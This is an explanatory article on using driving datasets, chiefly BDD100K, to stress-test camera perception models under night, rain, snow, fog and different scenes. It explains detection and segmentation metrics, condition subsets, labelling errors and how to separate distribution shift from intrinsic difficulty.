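# Driving datasets such as BDD100K as stress tests of perception under weather, lighting and traffic density

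## What the datasets contain and how perception is scored

A driving dataset is a collection of recordings from vehicles on public roads, with labels that people have added, such as boxes around cars and pedestrians, outlines of the road surface, and notes on the weather. Researchers mostly use these datasets to train and compare perception models, the neural networks that turn sensor data (here mostly camera images) into a description of the scene. Some datasets cover night, rain, snow, fog and heavy traffic as well as clear days, so researchers can also use them for stress tests, which are evaluations designed to expose weaknesses that the average score on ordinary test data hides. For example, a model can score well on average because most of its test images show dry streets in daylight, and still miss many pedestrians after dark.

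A perception model for a car's camera takes in an image of perhaps 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values each. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and assigns the object a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. Semantic segmentation does not separate objects of the same class, so two pedestrians walking side by side become one region (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*). The software that plans the car's path uses the model's output, so it does not account for a pedestrian the model misses.

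### BDD100K

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions presented BDD100K in 2018. Ordinary drivers recorded its 100,000 videos on more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States (Yu, Xian and colleagues, 2018, *BDD100K*). Each video lasts 40 seconds at 720p and 30 frames per second, for a total of about 1,100 hours, and the drivers' phones also logged position and motion. For most kinds of label, annotators worked only on the frame at the tenth second of each video. This rule is useful because it means nobody picked a frame for being interesting. The images are not fully independent, though, since each ride supplied about two videos on average.

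On those frames the annotators drew boxes for ten classes: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. They also marked objects that are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The average image has 9.7 cars but only 1.2 persons, because many of the videos show highways.

Each image also carries three tags, and most stress tests on BDD100K depend on them. The weather tag has six values, the scene tag six and the time-of-day tag three. *BDD100K* (2020), the supplement to the paper's later version, gives the counts:

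- Weather: 53,525 clear, 12,591 overcast, 7,888 snowy, 7,125 rainy, 7,066 partly cloudy, 181 foggy.
- Scene: 61,960 city street, 24,987 highway, 11,753 residential, 536 parking lot, 206 tunnel, 40 gas station.
- Time of day: 52,511 daytime, 39,986 night, 7,285 dawn or dusk.

The weather counts add up to about 88,400 images; the rest have no defined weather. BDD100K covers night better than any other hard condition. Rain and snow together make up 15% of the images, and fog hardly appears. Researchers outside Berkeley have fewer labeled images, because the labels of the official test images are not public. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) therefore uses 69,863 training images and 10,000 validation images. If fog is spread evenly over the dataset, the validation images include about 18 foggy ones. The weather tags don't record severity, so a drizzle and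 a cloudburst both count as rainy.

BDD100K has even less data for semantic segmentation, with pixel labels for only 10,000 images. *ACDC* (2021), which introduces a dataset devoted to bad conditions, reports that a manual check found fog, night, rain or snow in 1,346 of them.

These gaps make sense given BDD100K's purpose. Yu and colleagues listed their labelling software as the first contribution of their 2018 paper and the data as the second. By 2020 the title included "heterogeneous multitask learning", and the dataset supported ten tasks: image tagging, lane detection, drivable-area segmentation, object detection, semantic segmentation, instance segmentation (which separates neighbouring objects of one class), tracking boxes through a video, tracking segmented objects, domain adaptation (fitting a model to data unlike its training data) and imitation learning (learning to drive from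 recorded trips). The researchers wanted to know whether a network gains from learning several of these together. In one experiment in the supplement, learning the drivable area as well raised a network's lane-marking score from 26.5 to 30.0 with 10,000 training images, but made no real difference with 70,000 (34.1 alone, 33.9 together).

Testing robustness was also an aim of the dataset, though a secondary one. In *BDD100K*, the blog post that announced the release, Yu (2018) called diverse data especially important for testing robustness, and one of the first public challenges asked for models trained on American streets that would also work on images from Beijing. But the detection experiments in the 2020 supplement compare only city with non-city images and daytime with non-daytime images, not different kinds of weather. No one matched the night images to the day images by street or traffic,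 and drivers recorded wherever they happened to be, so the two groups can differ in more than light.

### Five other datasets

The datasets that researchers most often compare with BDD100K came from projects with different aims. KITTI, the oldest, was intended to provide demanding benchmarks for robotics, including stereo vision and 3D object detection, as *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun) explains. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes the six hours of traffic that a station wagon recorded for it. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) explains that Cityscapes deliberately excludes heavy rain and snow, on the grounds that such weather needs its own techniques and datasets.

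Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) chose the 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring dense traffic, rare objects, dangerous situations and varied weather. The share of rain in the dataset therefore cannot be used to estimate how often it rains in Boston or Singapore. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) presented the Waymo Open Dataset in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* and focused mainly on whether a model from one operating region still works in another.

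| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Conditions | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | One camera per car, phone GPS and motion sensor | Six weather tags, three times of day | Learning many tasks together |
| KITTI | Around Karlsruhe, Germany | Colour and greyscale stereo cameras, lidar (laser scanner), GPS | No night, no rain | Benchmarks for stereo vision, motion and 3D detection |
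| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | Stereo camera | Spring to autumn; no night, no heavy rain or snow | Labelling every pixel of city streets |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night | 3D detection and tracking with a full set of sensors |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | Of 1,000 training and validation scenes, 102 at night and 92 at dawn | Detection and tracking across regions |
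| ACDC | Switzerland | One camera | Fog, night, rain, snow | Semantic segmentation in bad conditions |

KITTI and Cityscapes can supply only the easy images in a weather comparison, so they usually serve as the source, the data a model was trained on. ACDC usually supplies the hard images the model is tested on. BDD100K, nuScenes and Waymo Open each contain easy and hard images from one recording effort, and BDD100K has by far the most separate recordings of the three.

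### From boxes to a score

A detector's box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's labeled box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by their combined area. If a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, the combined area is 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The model's box is correct at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.75 it is a false alarm and the car also counts as missed.

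The same kind of error lowers IoU more for small objects. A distant pedestrian may be 10 pixels wide and 25 high, and a sideways shift of 4 pixels then brings the IoU down to 0.43, a failure even at the 0.50 threshold. For the nuScenes detection score, Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between centres instead of by IoU, because a pedestrian covers so little ground that a slightly misplaced 3D box may not overlap the true one at all.

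Average precision (AP) summarizes all the boxes of one class in a single number. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the model outputs five pedestrian boxes. The evaluation goes through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence and, after each one, updates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real pedestrians found so far).

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
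|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after one smoothing step. Sun and colleagues write it as

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) | r′ ≥ r} dr

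where p is the precision at a given recall. In words: at every level of recall r, take the best precision that the model reaches at that recall or a higher one. Up to a recall of 0.25 the best precision is 1.00. From 0.25 to 0.75 it is 0.75, because box 4 does better than box 3. Beyond 0.75 it is zero, since the model never found the fourth pedestrian. The area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625, so the AP is 62.5.

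The missed pedestrian caps the AP at 75 here, however good the other boxes are. AP also depends on the order of the boxes. If the same five boxes came from a night scene, box 2, the false alarm, might be a reflection to which the model gives a confidence of 0.97. That box would then move to the top of the list, and the best precision at every recall up to 0.75 would become 0.75. The AP would fall to 56.3, even though the model had found the same pedestrians and raised the same false alarms.

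mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50. The stricter convention, which comes from COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and many papers call this mean simply "AP". Every class has equal weight in mAP, even though BDD100K has almost a million cars and little more than a hundred trains. A handful of trains in a condition subset (the images that share a tag or property) can therefore change the subset's mAP.

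The calculation of AP also differs between datasets. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues discard the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10% and average over four matching distances, from half a metre to four metres. The Waymo software adds conservative extra points wherever the curve has a gap in recall of more than 0.05. AP scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even if the images are equally difficult.

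### From pixels to a score

For semantic segmentation the IoU applies to pixels instead of boxes. Cordts and colleagues give it for one class as

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

with TP the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP those it assigns wrongly and FN those it overlooks, all summed over the whole test set. The mean over classes is mIoU.

Because the sum runs over pixels, large objects dominate it, as Cordts and colleagues warn. If one person close to the camera fills 40,000 pixels and ten distant people fill 400 each, a model that labels the near person perfectly and misses the other ten gets an IoU of 40,000 / 44,000, or 0.91, for the class person. Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of smaller objects. When they halved the resolution of the correct labels and scored the result as a prediction, the ordinary IoU hardly changed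 but the size-weighted score clearly fell. Most stress tests report only the ordinary mIoU, which a distant pedestrian in the dark barely affects.

The mean can also understate how well a network recognizes a particular class. One segmentation network that Yu and colleagues trained and tested on BDD100K reached an IoU of 95.3 for road and 0.0 for train, with a mean of 55.2 over 19 classes. Per-class scores are therefore more useful than the mean for judging whether a car will keep to the road at night.

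### Relative drop

A stress test compares a score in an easy condition with a score in a hard one. The usual summary is the relative drop, which is the easy score minus the hard score, divided by the easy score.

relative drop = (easy score − hard score) / easy score

A relative drop in detection performance means little unless the reader knows which score it came from. The 2020 supplement to *BDD100K* reports results for a detector trained on 30,000 daytime images. Its mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, was 30.6 on daytime test images and 23.6 on images from night, dawn and dusk, a drop of 7.0 points, or 23%. For the same model and images, the relative drop is 18% at an IoU threshold of 0.50 (from 56.0 to 46.1), 26% at 0.75, and 36% for small objects alone (from 16.4 to 10.5).

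Dividing the drop in score by the score in easy conditions makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but it can hide which one performs better in hard conditions. A model that goes from 50 by day to 35 by night has a relative drop of 30%, and one that goes from 30 to 24 has a drop of 20%. The second looks more robust, but the first scores 11 points higher at night. A stress test report therefore needs both original scores next to the drop.

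### Three kinds of stress test

The meaning of a drop in score depends on where the easy and hard images come from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tie every stress test to a "contract", an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave, such as "This detector finds pedestrians as reliably in rain as on dry days." They distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations.

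A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some feature and scores each subgroup. With BDD100K this means sorting the validation images by tag. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that accept class names as text, reports scores in this way for each weather and time of day. Ten years earlier, Cordts and colleagues scored one segmentation network on the whole Cityscapes test set and on eight subsets of it, split by city size, location and season. Most subsets differed from the whole by less than 1.5 points, but the network did 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year. They suspected the softer light of cloudy autumn days. To check, they split the images again by the outside temperature that the car had logged, and found a gain of 4.5 points on cold days and a loss of 0.9 on warm ones. This suggests that the network's score varied with the light even in a dataset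 without bad weather, and that bright sun was harder than cloud. But temperature is only a stand-in for cloud, and the subgroups in any stratified test may differ in ways that nobody tagged.

A shifted evaluation draws its test data from a different distribution than the training data. For example, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tests them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC. The country and the camera change along with the weather, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to weather alone. Class lists can also differ between datasets, which *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) treats as a separate confounder. This problem is small between Cityscapes and BDD100K, because BDD100K includes all eight Cityscapes object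 classes, but it is larger between a driving dataset and a general photo collection.

A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an input and checks how this affects the output. For example, a perception model can be run on a clear street image and on a copy with simulated fog. Foggy Cityscapes consists of such copies, and Virtual KITTI 2 renders the same computer-generated drives in clear light, fog, rain and at sunset. Every car is in the same position in both versions, so if the model detects a car in the clear image but misses it in the foggy one, the fog caused the miss. The main limitation is that simulated fog may not look like real fog.

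A test on such pairs is contrastive only if it compares the results pair by pair. D'Amour and colleagues count images with added noise as a shifted evaluation when the tester only averages the score over all of them, because the average can hide which individual cases went wrong. For example, if a model misses ten pedestrians in fog that it detected in clear weather, but detects ten others that it had missed, its recall stays the same. Only a pair-by-pair comparison reveals these changes, and many studies that have the pairs never make one.

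D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. On ordinary test images, the copies were 75.9% correct, with a spread of about 0.1 points. Their scores differed more on stress tests, and the same happened with the medical and language models in the study. This matters for any driving study that tests a single trained network. A gap of a point or two between two detectors at night may come from the seeds, and a tester has to train each detector several times to rule that out.

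## Choosing the conditions and checking the labels

A tester can select BDD100K images by condition with a few lines of code. For example, keeping only the images tagged "rainy" and "night" leaves 286 of the 10,000 validation images. Before scoring a model on them, the tester needs to know whether 286 images are enough, whether it was raining in them, and whether the bounding boxes cover the pedestrians.

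### How many images each condition has

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* tabulates the detection images by their weather and time-of-day tags. Each cell gives the number of validation images, followed by the number of training images in brackets.

| Weather tag | Daytime | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,764 (12,454) | 307 (2,004) | 3,274 (22,884) |
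| Partly cloudy | 638 (4,262) | 95 (570) | 5 (49) |
| Overcast | 1,039 (7,551) | 182 (1,147) | 18 (72) |
| Rainy | 396 (2,522) | 55 (328) | 286 (2,208) |
| Snowy | 422 (2,862) | 74 (436) | 273 (2,249) |
| Foggy | 5 (48) | 1 (15) | 7 (67) |
| Undefined | 994 (7,029) | 64 (527) | 66 (442) |

The validation set has only 13 foggy images, too few for a meaningful score. The tags "overcast" and "partly cloudy" appear on 32% of daytime validation images but only 0.6% of nighttime ones, probably because annotators could not see clouds in a dark sky. If so, "clear" at night means little more than "no rain, snow or fog in the picture".

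The table also shows that splitting the images by weather alone mixes in the effect of time of day. About 61% of the clear validation images were taken at night, against 39% of the rainy ones and 1.5% of the overcast ones. Comparing "clear" with "overcast" therefore mostly compares night with day, and a detector could easily seem to improve under clouds. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used the weather tags to form clear, rainy and snowy validation subsets of 725 images each. If the clear images were drawn at random, about 440 of them showed night scenes, compared with about 280 of the rainy ones. The clear subset would then be darker than the rainy one, making the effect of rain look milder than it is. The paper kept the subsets equal in size because, it reports, AP tends to fall as a test set grows.

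BDD100K's smaller set for semantic segmentation has a different mix of conditions from the full set of 100,000 images. Yu and colleagues say its 10,000 images come from videos sampled at random from the whole dataset. If so, the shares of night, rain, snow and fog should be close in the two sets. The hand count in *ACDC* can be used to check this.

| Condition | Expected in a random 10,000 | Found by hand |
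|---|---|---|
| Fog | 18 | 23 |
| Snow | 789 | 765 |
| Rain | 713 | 213 |
| Night | about 4,000 | 345 |

Fog and snow are about as common in BDD100K's segmentation images as in the full dataset, but night is less than a tenth as common, too large a gap to be chance. Some step in the selection must have removed most of the dark images. A tester who assumed that 40% of the segmentation images were taken at night, as in the full dataset, would greatly overestimate how many night images there are.

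Part of the shortfall in rainy images may come from how they were counted. The four numbers add up to 1,346, the total number of adverse images, so an image of a rainy night is counted under only one condition. *RaidaR* (2021), which introduces a dataset of rainy streets, reports 253 rainy BDD100K images with full segmentation labels, 40 more than *ACDC*.

Dividing the 345 night images into training and test data leaves very few for testing. *Disentangle then Parse* (2023), a study of night-time segmentation, used them as a supplementary benchmark with 314 for training and 31 for validation, so each validation image makes up about 3% of the test.

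### Wrong and vague tags

Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted to measure how much worse detectors trained on clear BDD100K images perform in rain. They noticed that several images tagged "rainy" showed clear or cloudy weather, so they selected the truly rainy ones by hand. They also chose clear and rainy test sets with nearly the same number of labeled objects, for example 13,721 and 13,724 vehicles.

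Selecting by hand from the images tagged "rainy" removes the dry ones but misses rainy images tagged "clear". It may also favour heavy rain, which is easier to see in a photograph than drizzle.

A little algebra shows what wrong tags do to a result. Let C be a model's score on truly clear images and R its score on truly rainy ones. Suppose that a share a of the "rainy" images is really dry, that a share b of the "clear" images is really rainy, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with how hard an image is. If the score of a mixed subset is roughly the weighted mean of the two scores (for AP this is only an approximation), the measured drop is

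[(1 − b)C + bR] − [(1 − a)R + aC] = (1 − a − b)(C − R)

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, a true drop of 10 points is measured as 7.5 points. Random tag errors therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

Nobody seems to have published a and b for BDD100K. The closest available figure is the accuracy of a network that Yu and colleagues trained to predict the tags from the images, which averaged only around 50 to 60% across weather and scene types. The network's error rate is not the tags' error rate, because the network had only 130 foggy training images and had to separate "clear" from "partly cloudy" and "partly cloudy" from "overcast", where two careful people could disagree. The result shows that the tags are hard to infer from the picture, so such a classifier is unsuitable for correcting them.

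Some of the vagueness comes from the tag scheme. BDD100K has a single list for clouds, rain, snow and fog, so an overcast street that is still wet after a shower could reasonably be tagged "overcast" or "rainy". *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) describes a dataset of 503,875 images with a finer scheme. Three annotators separately tagged each image for the type of weather, its intensity, the sky, the ground and the light, among other things, and a label needed at least two votes. Tags like these let a tester separate falling rain from a wet road.

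When Modhugu (2020) asked on the BDD100K mailing list how the sensors had survived rain and snow (*Data collection in different challenging weather conditions*), Fisher Yu replied that the drivers' phones sat on the dashboard, behind the windshield, and that raindrops and wipers on the glass were the main interference. A low score on the dataset's rainy images therefore partly measures how a model copes with a wet windshield, which matters less for a car whose camera has its own cleaning system.

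### Objects the annotator could not see

Mistakes in the object labels are a separate problem, and they are worse at night, with strong evidence for segmentation. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), which introduced the Dark Zurich set of night images, reports a detailed inspection of BDD100K's 345 night images. About 70% had severe labelling errors, especially in dark regions, and were unsuitable for evaluation, which leaves roughly 100 usable images.

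*ACDC* also calls these labels unreliable, but it cites the Dark Zurich inspection, so it is not independent evidence. The inspectors were also presenting a competing dataset. Still, their explanation is plausible: BDD100K's annotators labelled night images the same way as day images, although parts of a night image can be too dark for anyone to identify. Annotators for Dark Zurich and ACDC could consult a picture of the same place in good conditions. Even with that help, Dark Zurich's labels were consistent on only 93.5% of the labelled pixels.

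*Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports a different fault in the segmentation labels. Some objects had correct outlines but the wrong class, which the paper attributes to a systematic error in the labelling tool. The researchers relabelled these objects as "void", which training and scoring ignore, in about a fifth of the 7,000 images they used. This prevents correct predictions from being penalized, but it also removes the affected objects from the test.

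Using more annotators reduces labelling errors but does not eliminate them. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) describes NightCity, a set of 4,297 night images from several large cities. Two people labelled each image, and a third could correct the labels where they differed. The third person corrected 47.9% of the disputed pixels. Three years later, *Disentangle then Parse* still found missing and wrong labels in NightCity and introduced a corrected version, NightCity-fine.

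In object detection, the main labeling problem is a real object without an annotated box. If a model finds a pedestrian whom the annotator overlooked, the evaluation counts the model's box as a false alarm. Suppose a night subset contains six pedestrians. Four stand under street lights and have annotated boxes, and two stand in shadow and have none. Detector A finds three of the lit pedestrians and both of those in shadow. In order of confidence, its boxes fall on a lit pedestrian, one in shadow, a lit one, one in shadow and a lit one. Detector B finds only three lit pedestrians. Neither detector draws a box where there is no one.

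Detector A, scored against the annotator's four boxes, has a precision of 1/1 at a recall of 0.25, 2/3 at 0.50 and 3/5 at 0.75. Its AP is 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) = 0.567, or 56.7%. With complete labels, all five of its boxes would be correct and it would have found five of the six pedestrians, for an AP of 83.3%.

| | AP with the annotator's 4 boxes | AP with all 6 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
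| Detector A (sees in the dark) | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Detector B (does not) | 75.0 | 50.0 |

The missing labels reverse the ranking. Detector A loses 27 points because its correct detections of unlabeled pedestrians count as errors, and detector B gains 25 because the pedestrians it misses have no labels. Random tag errors shrink the measured drop, but missing boxes can raise or lower a night score, and they most hurt the scores of models that detect objects best in the dark. AP depends on how a detector ranks its boxes by confidence, so detector A would also have scored 75.0 against the annotator's boxes if it had been least confident about the two pedestrians in shadow.

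In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) looked for real errors in BDD100K's boxes. They trained a detector, ranked places by how much its output disagreed with the labels, and checked the top 200 by hand. They found at least 34 label errors: 26 wrong classes, 3 badly placed boxes, 3 boxes around background and 2 missing boxes. The test images had about 17,000 boxes, so the dataset looks clean.

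But two features of the search limit that conclusion. Schubert and colleagues used only clear daytime images because they wanted the best possible labels, and their ranking is poor at finding missing boxes. The top 200 contained one missing box on COCO and none on Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs. When they looked only at places where the detector found an object and no label overlapped it, they found 125 missing boxes on COCO and 175 on Pascal VOC. They did not report this second search for BDD100K, so the 2 missing boxes found there are weak evidence of how many there are.

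Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people annotate four datasets again, including KITTI and Cityscapes. Missing boxes were the most common error in all four. Expert reviewers found that the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, although the KITTI figure includes regions that its official evaluation ignores. Most of the missing objects were small or ambiguous. When the researchers counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the number of missing boxes in KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961.

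Detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same, which suggests that reversals like the one in the example are uncommon. But these audits did not check the labels that matter most for a night test of detection, because KITTI and Cityscapes have no night images and Schubert and colleagues left out BDD100K's night images.

### A procedure before the first test

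A tester can do most of the checking in a few days. Checking the test images is more useful than checking the training images. When Schubert and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20% of BDD100K's training labels, one detector's mAP50 fell only from 52.1 to 50.3 and another's from 56.8 to 52.9.

1. Count images and objects in every cell. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* used six combinations of scene and time of day. It required at least 200 images and 1,000 vehicles for a vehicle test, and at least 200 images and 500 people for a test on people. All six passed for vehicles, but only three did for people: highways at night had 1,007 test images with 94 people in them. In the weather table above, a minimum of 200 validation images leaves nine of the 18 cells with a defined weather tag.

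2. Draw a random sample from each remaining cell, including the clear ones, and inspect it. *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam videos from around the world, offers a model. Its makers drew 225 segments at random by continent and by day or night, with at most one segment per uploaded video. In BDD100K, the first part of the file name can serve the same purpose, since up to 48 images share it. The inspector should judge the weather without seeing the tag. Penquitt and colleagues found that on some datasets annotators tended to accept a class that the task had already suggested to them.

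3. Estimate the error rates. If 12 of 100 "rainy" images turn out dry, a is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 20%. The same exercise on the "clear" images gives b, and the formula above then shows how much of the drop the tags may hide. In *CROWD* the reviewers found no wrong day or night label among the 225, which still allows a rate of up to 1.7%. The inspector should also note every visible pedestrian or car without a box, separately for day and night. Where a region is too dark to judge, the tester can mark it as an ignore region, so that the evaluation discards any unmatched detection there instead of counting a false alarm.

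4. Merge or drop the small cells. Fog has to go, whatever it is merged with, because a group of "fog and rain" would be almost entirely rain. For other cells, the choice of what to merge matters. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* compared one detector's recall and false alarms on vehicles across conditions. By day, the results in rain, snow and overcast weather were about as close to those in clear weather as two samples of the same condition were to each other. At night, they were around four times as far away. For vehicles, then, merging rain with snow by day loses little, while merging rainy days with rainy nights mixes two different tests. A tester who wants to measure such distances should use training images, so that the test results do not decide the grouping.

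5. Write the rule down before running any model on the test images: which tags define each subset, the minimum counts, which images the inspection removed, and which scores to report. Otherwise it is easy to drop a cell because its result looks odd. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* shows how hard this is even for careful researchers. They fixed the rule for choosing their vehicle groups before training, but they had used the later test images to set one of its thresholds, and they disclosed this. For the study on people they kept the same groups and did not touch the test images until the protocol was final.

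## Comparing conditions within one dataset

Once the subsets are fixed, the simplest stress test is to score one trained model on each of them. Bernotas (2026), in *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, did this with five detectors pretrained on COCO. Bernotas fine-tuned each on 60,000 BDD100K images from all conditions and scored it on 10,000 others. The scores are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

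| Detector | Day | Night | Relative drop, day to night | Clear | Rainy | Snowy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8s | 29.3 | 26.9 | 8% | 27.6 | 28.8 | 26.0 |
| YOLOv12s | 29.5 | 27.0 | 8% | 27.9 | 29.5 | 26.7 |
| RT-DETR-L | 31.4 | 26.8 | 15% | 28.8 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.9 | 18.6 | 7% | 18.8 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| RetinaNet | 11.1 | 9.8 | 12% | 9.9 | 11.4 | 10.2 |

All five detectors that Bernotas trained do worse at night. RT-DETR-L, the only transformer among them, leads the YOLO models by about two points by day but has no lead at night. Its higher average score doesn't show this. Bernotas trained each detector only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

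Four of the five detectors seem to do better in rain than in clear weather, partly because the clear subset contains a much larger share of night images. The train class may also contribute. The test images contain only 15 trains, and no detector got an AP above 0.6 out of 100 for the class, which pulls down the mean over ten classes. The usual COCO software leaves a class out of the mean when a subset contains no object of that class. For YOLOv8s, leaving out trains would raise the overall score from 28.5 to 31.7, a bigger change than between day and night. If Bernotas's software works the same way and the rainy images show no trains, the rain score would be about three points higher for that reason alone. This is a conjecture, but a tester can avoid the problem by dropping the class everywhere, as Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025) did in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected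 Autonomous Vehicles*.

Bernotas's thesis describes its test images as a random draw from the official training set, but the counts it reports for them match those of the official validation set for every weather and time-of-day tag. If the tests ran on the validation images, which were also used to pick the best version of each detector, the scores are slightly too high, though the comparison of day with night would hardly change.

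A low night score does not by itself show that a model failed to generalise to conditions missing from its training data, since about 40% of the training images here show night. Some of the drop must come from the night images themselves, in which a pedestrian in a dark coat may be barely visible to anyone. More night images in the training data help against distribution shift, but this intrinsic difficulty may call for better headlights, a more sensitive camera or another kind of sensor.

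*WILDS* (2020) introduces a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. Its wheat-head detector scored 49.6 on images from new places, but 63.3 when the training data included images like the test images, so distribution shift explains much of the low score. The researchers reached a different conclusion about records of New York police stops, which they left out of the collection. They trained a model to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, and it did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training it specifically on those groups did not help, so the researchers concluded that the records for those groups were probably noisier.

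### Training on each condition

To separate the two causes on driving images, a tester trains one copy of a network on day images and another on night images, with the same number of images and the same training schedule, and tests both copies on both subsets. If S(day→night) is the score of the day-trained model on night images, the drop splits as follows:

gap = S(day→day) − S(day→night)

distribution shift = S(night→night) − S(day→night)

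intrinsic difficulty = S(day→day) − S(night→night)

The last two lines add up to the first. The distribution shift line compares two models on the same night images, so the difficulty of those images cancels out.

Yu and colleagues ran this experiment on BDD100K with a ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Each training set had 30,000 images, and the scores are AP averaged over IoU thresholds. "Non-daytime" covers night, dawn and dusk.

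| Trained on | Tested on daytime | Tested on non-daytime | Tested on all validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.3 |

The gap for the daytime model is 7.0 points, and training on non-daytime images recovers 1.7 of them. By this calculation, distribution shift accounts for about a quarter of the gap and intrinsic difficulty for the rest.

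In the bottom row, the model trained on a random mix scored 26.0 on non-daytime images, 0.7 more than the model trained only on those. With the mixed model as the reference, 2.4 points of the gap are recoverable and 4.6 remain. The 5.3 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on intrinsic difficulty than to a measurement of it, since another training set may do better still. The mix is also the sensible choice for a car that drives around the clock, because it scores 1.1 points lower than daytime training by day and 2.4 higher at other times.

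Yu and colleagues repeated the design with city streets and everything else, and here the calculation breaks down.

| Trained on | Tested on city | Tested on non-city | Tested on all validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 | 28.8 |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Random mix | 28.7 | 26.6 | 28.3 |

The city model scores 3.0 points lower on non-city images than on city images. On the same non-city images, the non-city model scores 2.2 points lower than the city model. The formula therefore gives a distribution shift of −2.2 points, which makes no sense as a measure of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar images. The non-city model is the weaker detector on both test sets.

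A likely reason is that equal numbers of images do not mean equal numbers of boxes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* counts people and vehicles in BDD100K's training images by scene and by day or night (it leaves out dawn and dusk). Scaled to 30,000 images, the counts come to roughly this:

| 30,000 images of | People, including riders | Cars, trucks and buses |
|---|---|---|
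| City streets | 60,000 | 329,000 |
| Highways and residential streets | 10,000 | 315,000 |
| Day | 57,000 | 354,000 |
| Night | 22,000 | 284,000 |

City images contain about as many vehicles as non-city images but six times as many people. Since mAP weights every class equally, a model trained on few pedestrians and riders scores much lower. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the counts. The non-city set may also have been too small. Only about 26,300 public training images carry a scene tag other than "city street", so the set either had fewer than 30,000 images or used a wider definition of non-city.

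The same handicap probably affects the night result. The night training images contain fewer than half as many people as the day images, so 25.3 may understate what night training can achieve. If so, distribution shift accounts for more than 1.7 points. The random mix scored higher, which fits this explanation, though the difference is only 0.7 points. A tester could check by training the night model on 15,000 and then on 30,000 images. If the score is still rising steeply at 30,000, a shortage of examples explains some of the apparent intrinsic difficulty.

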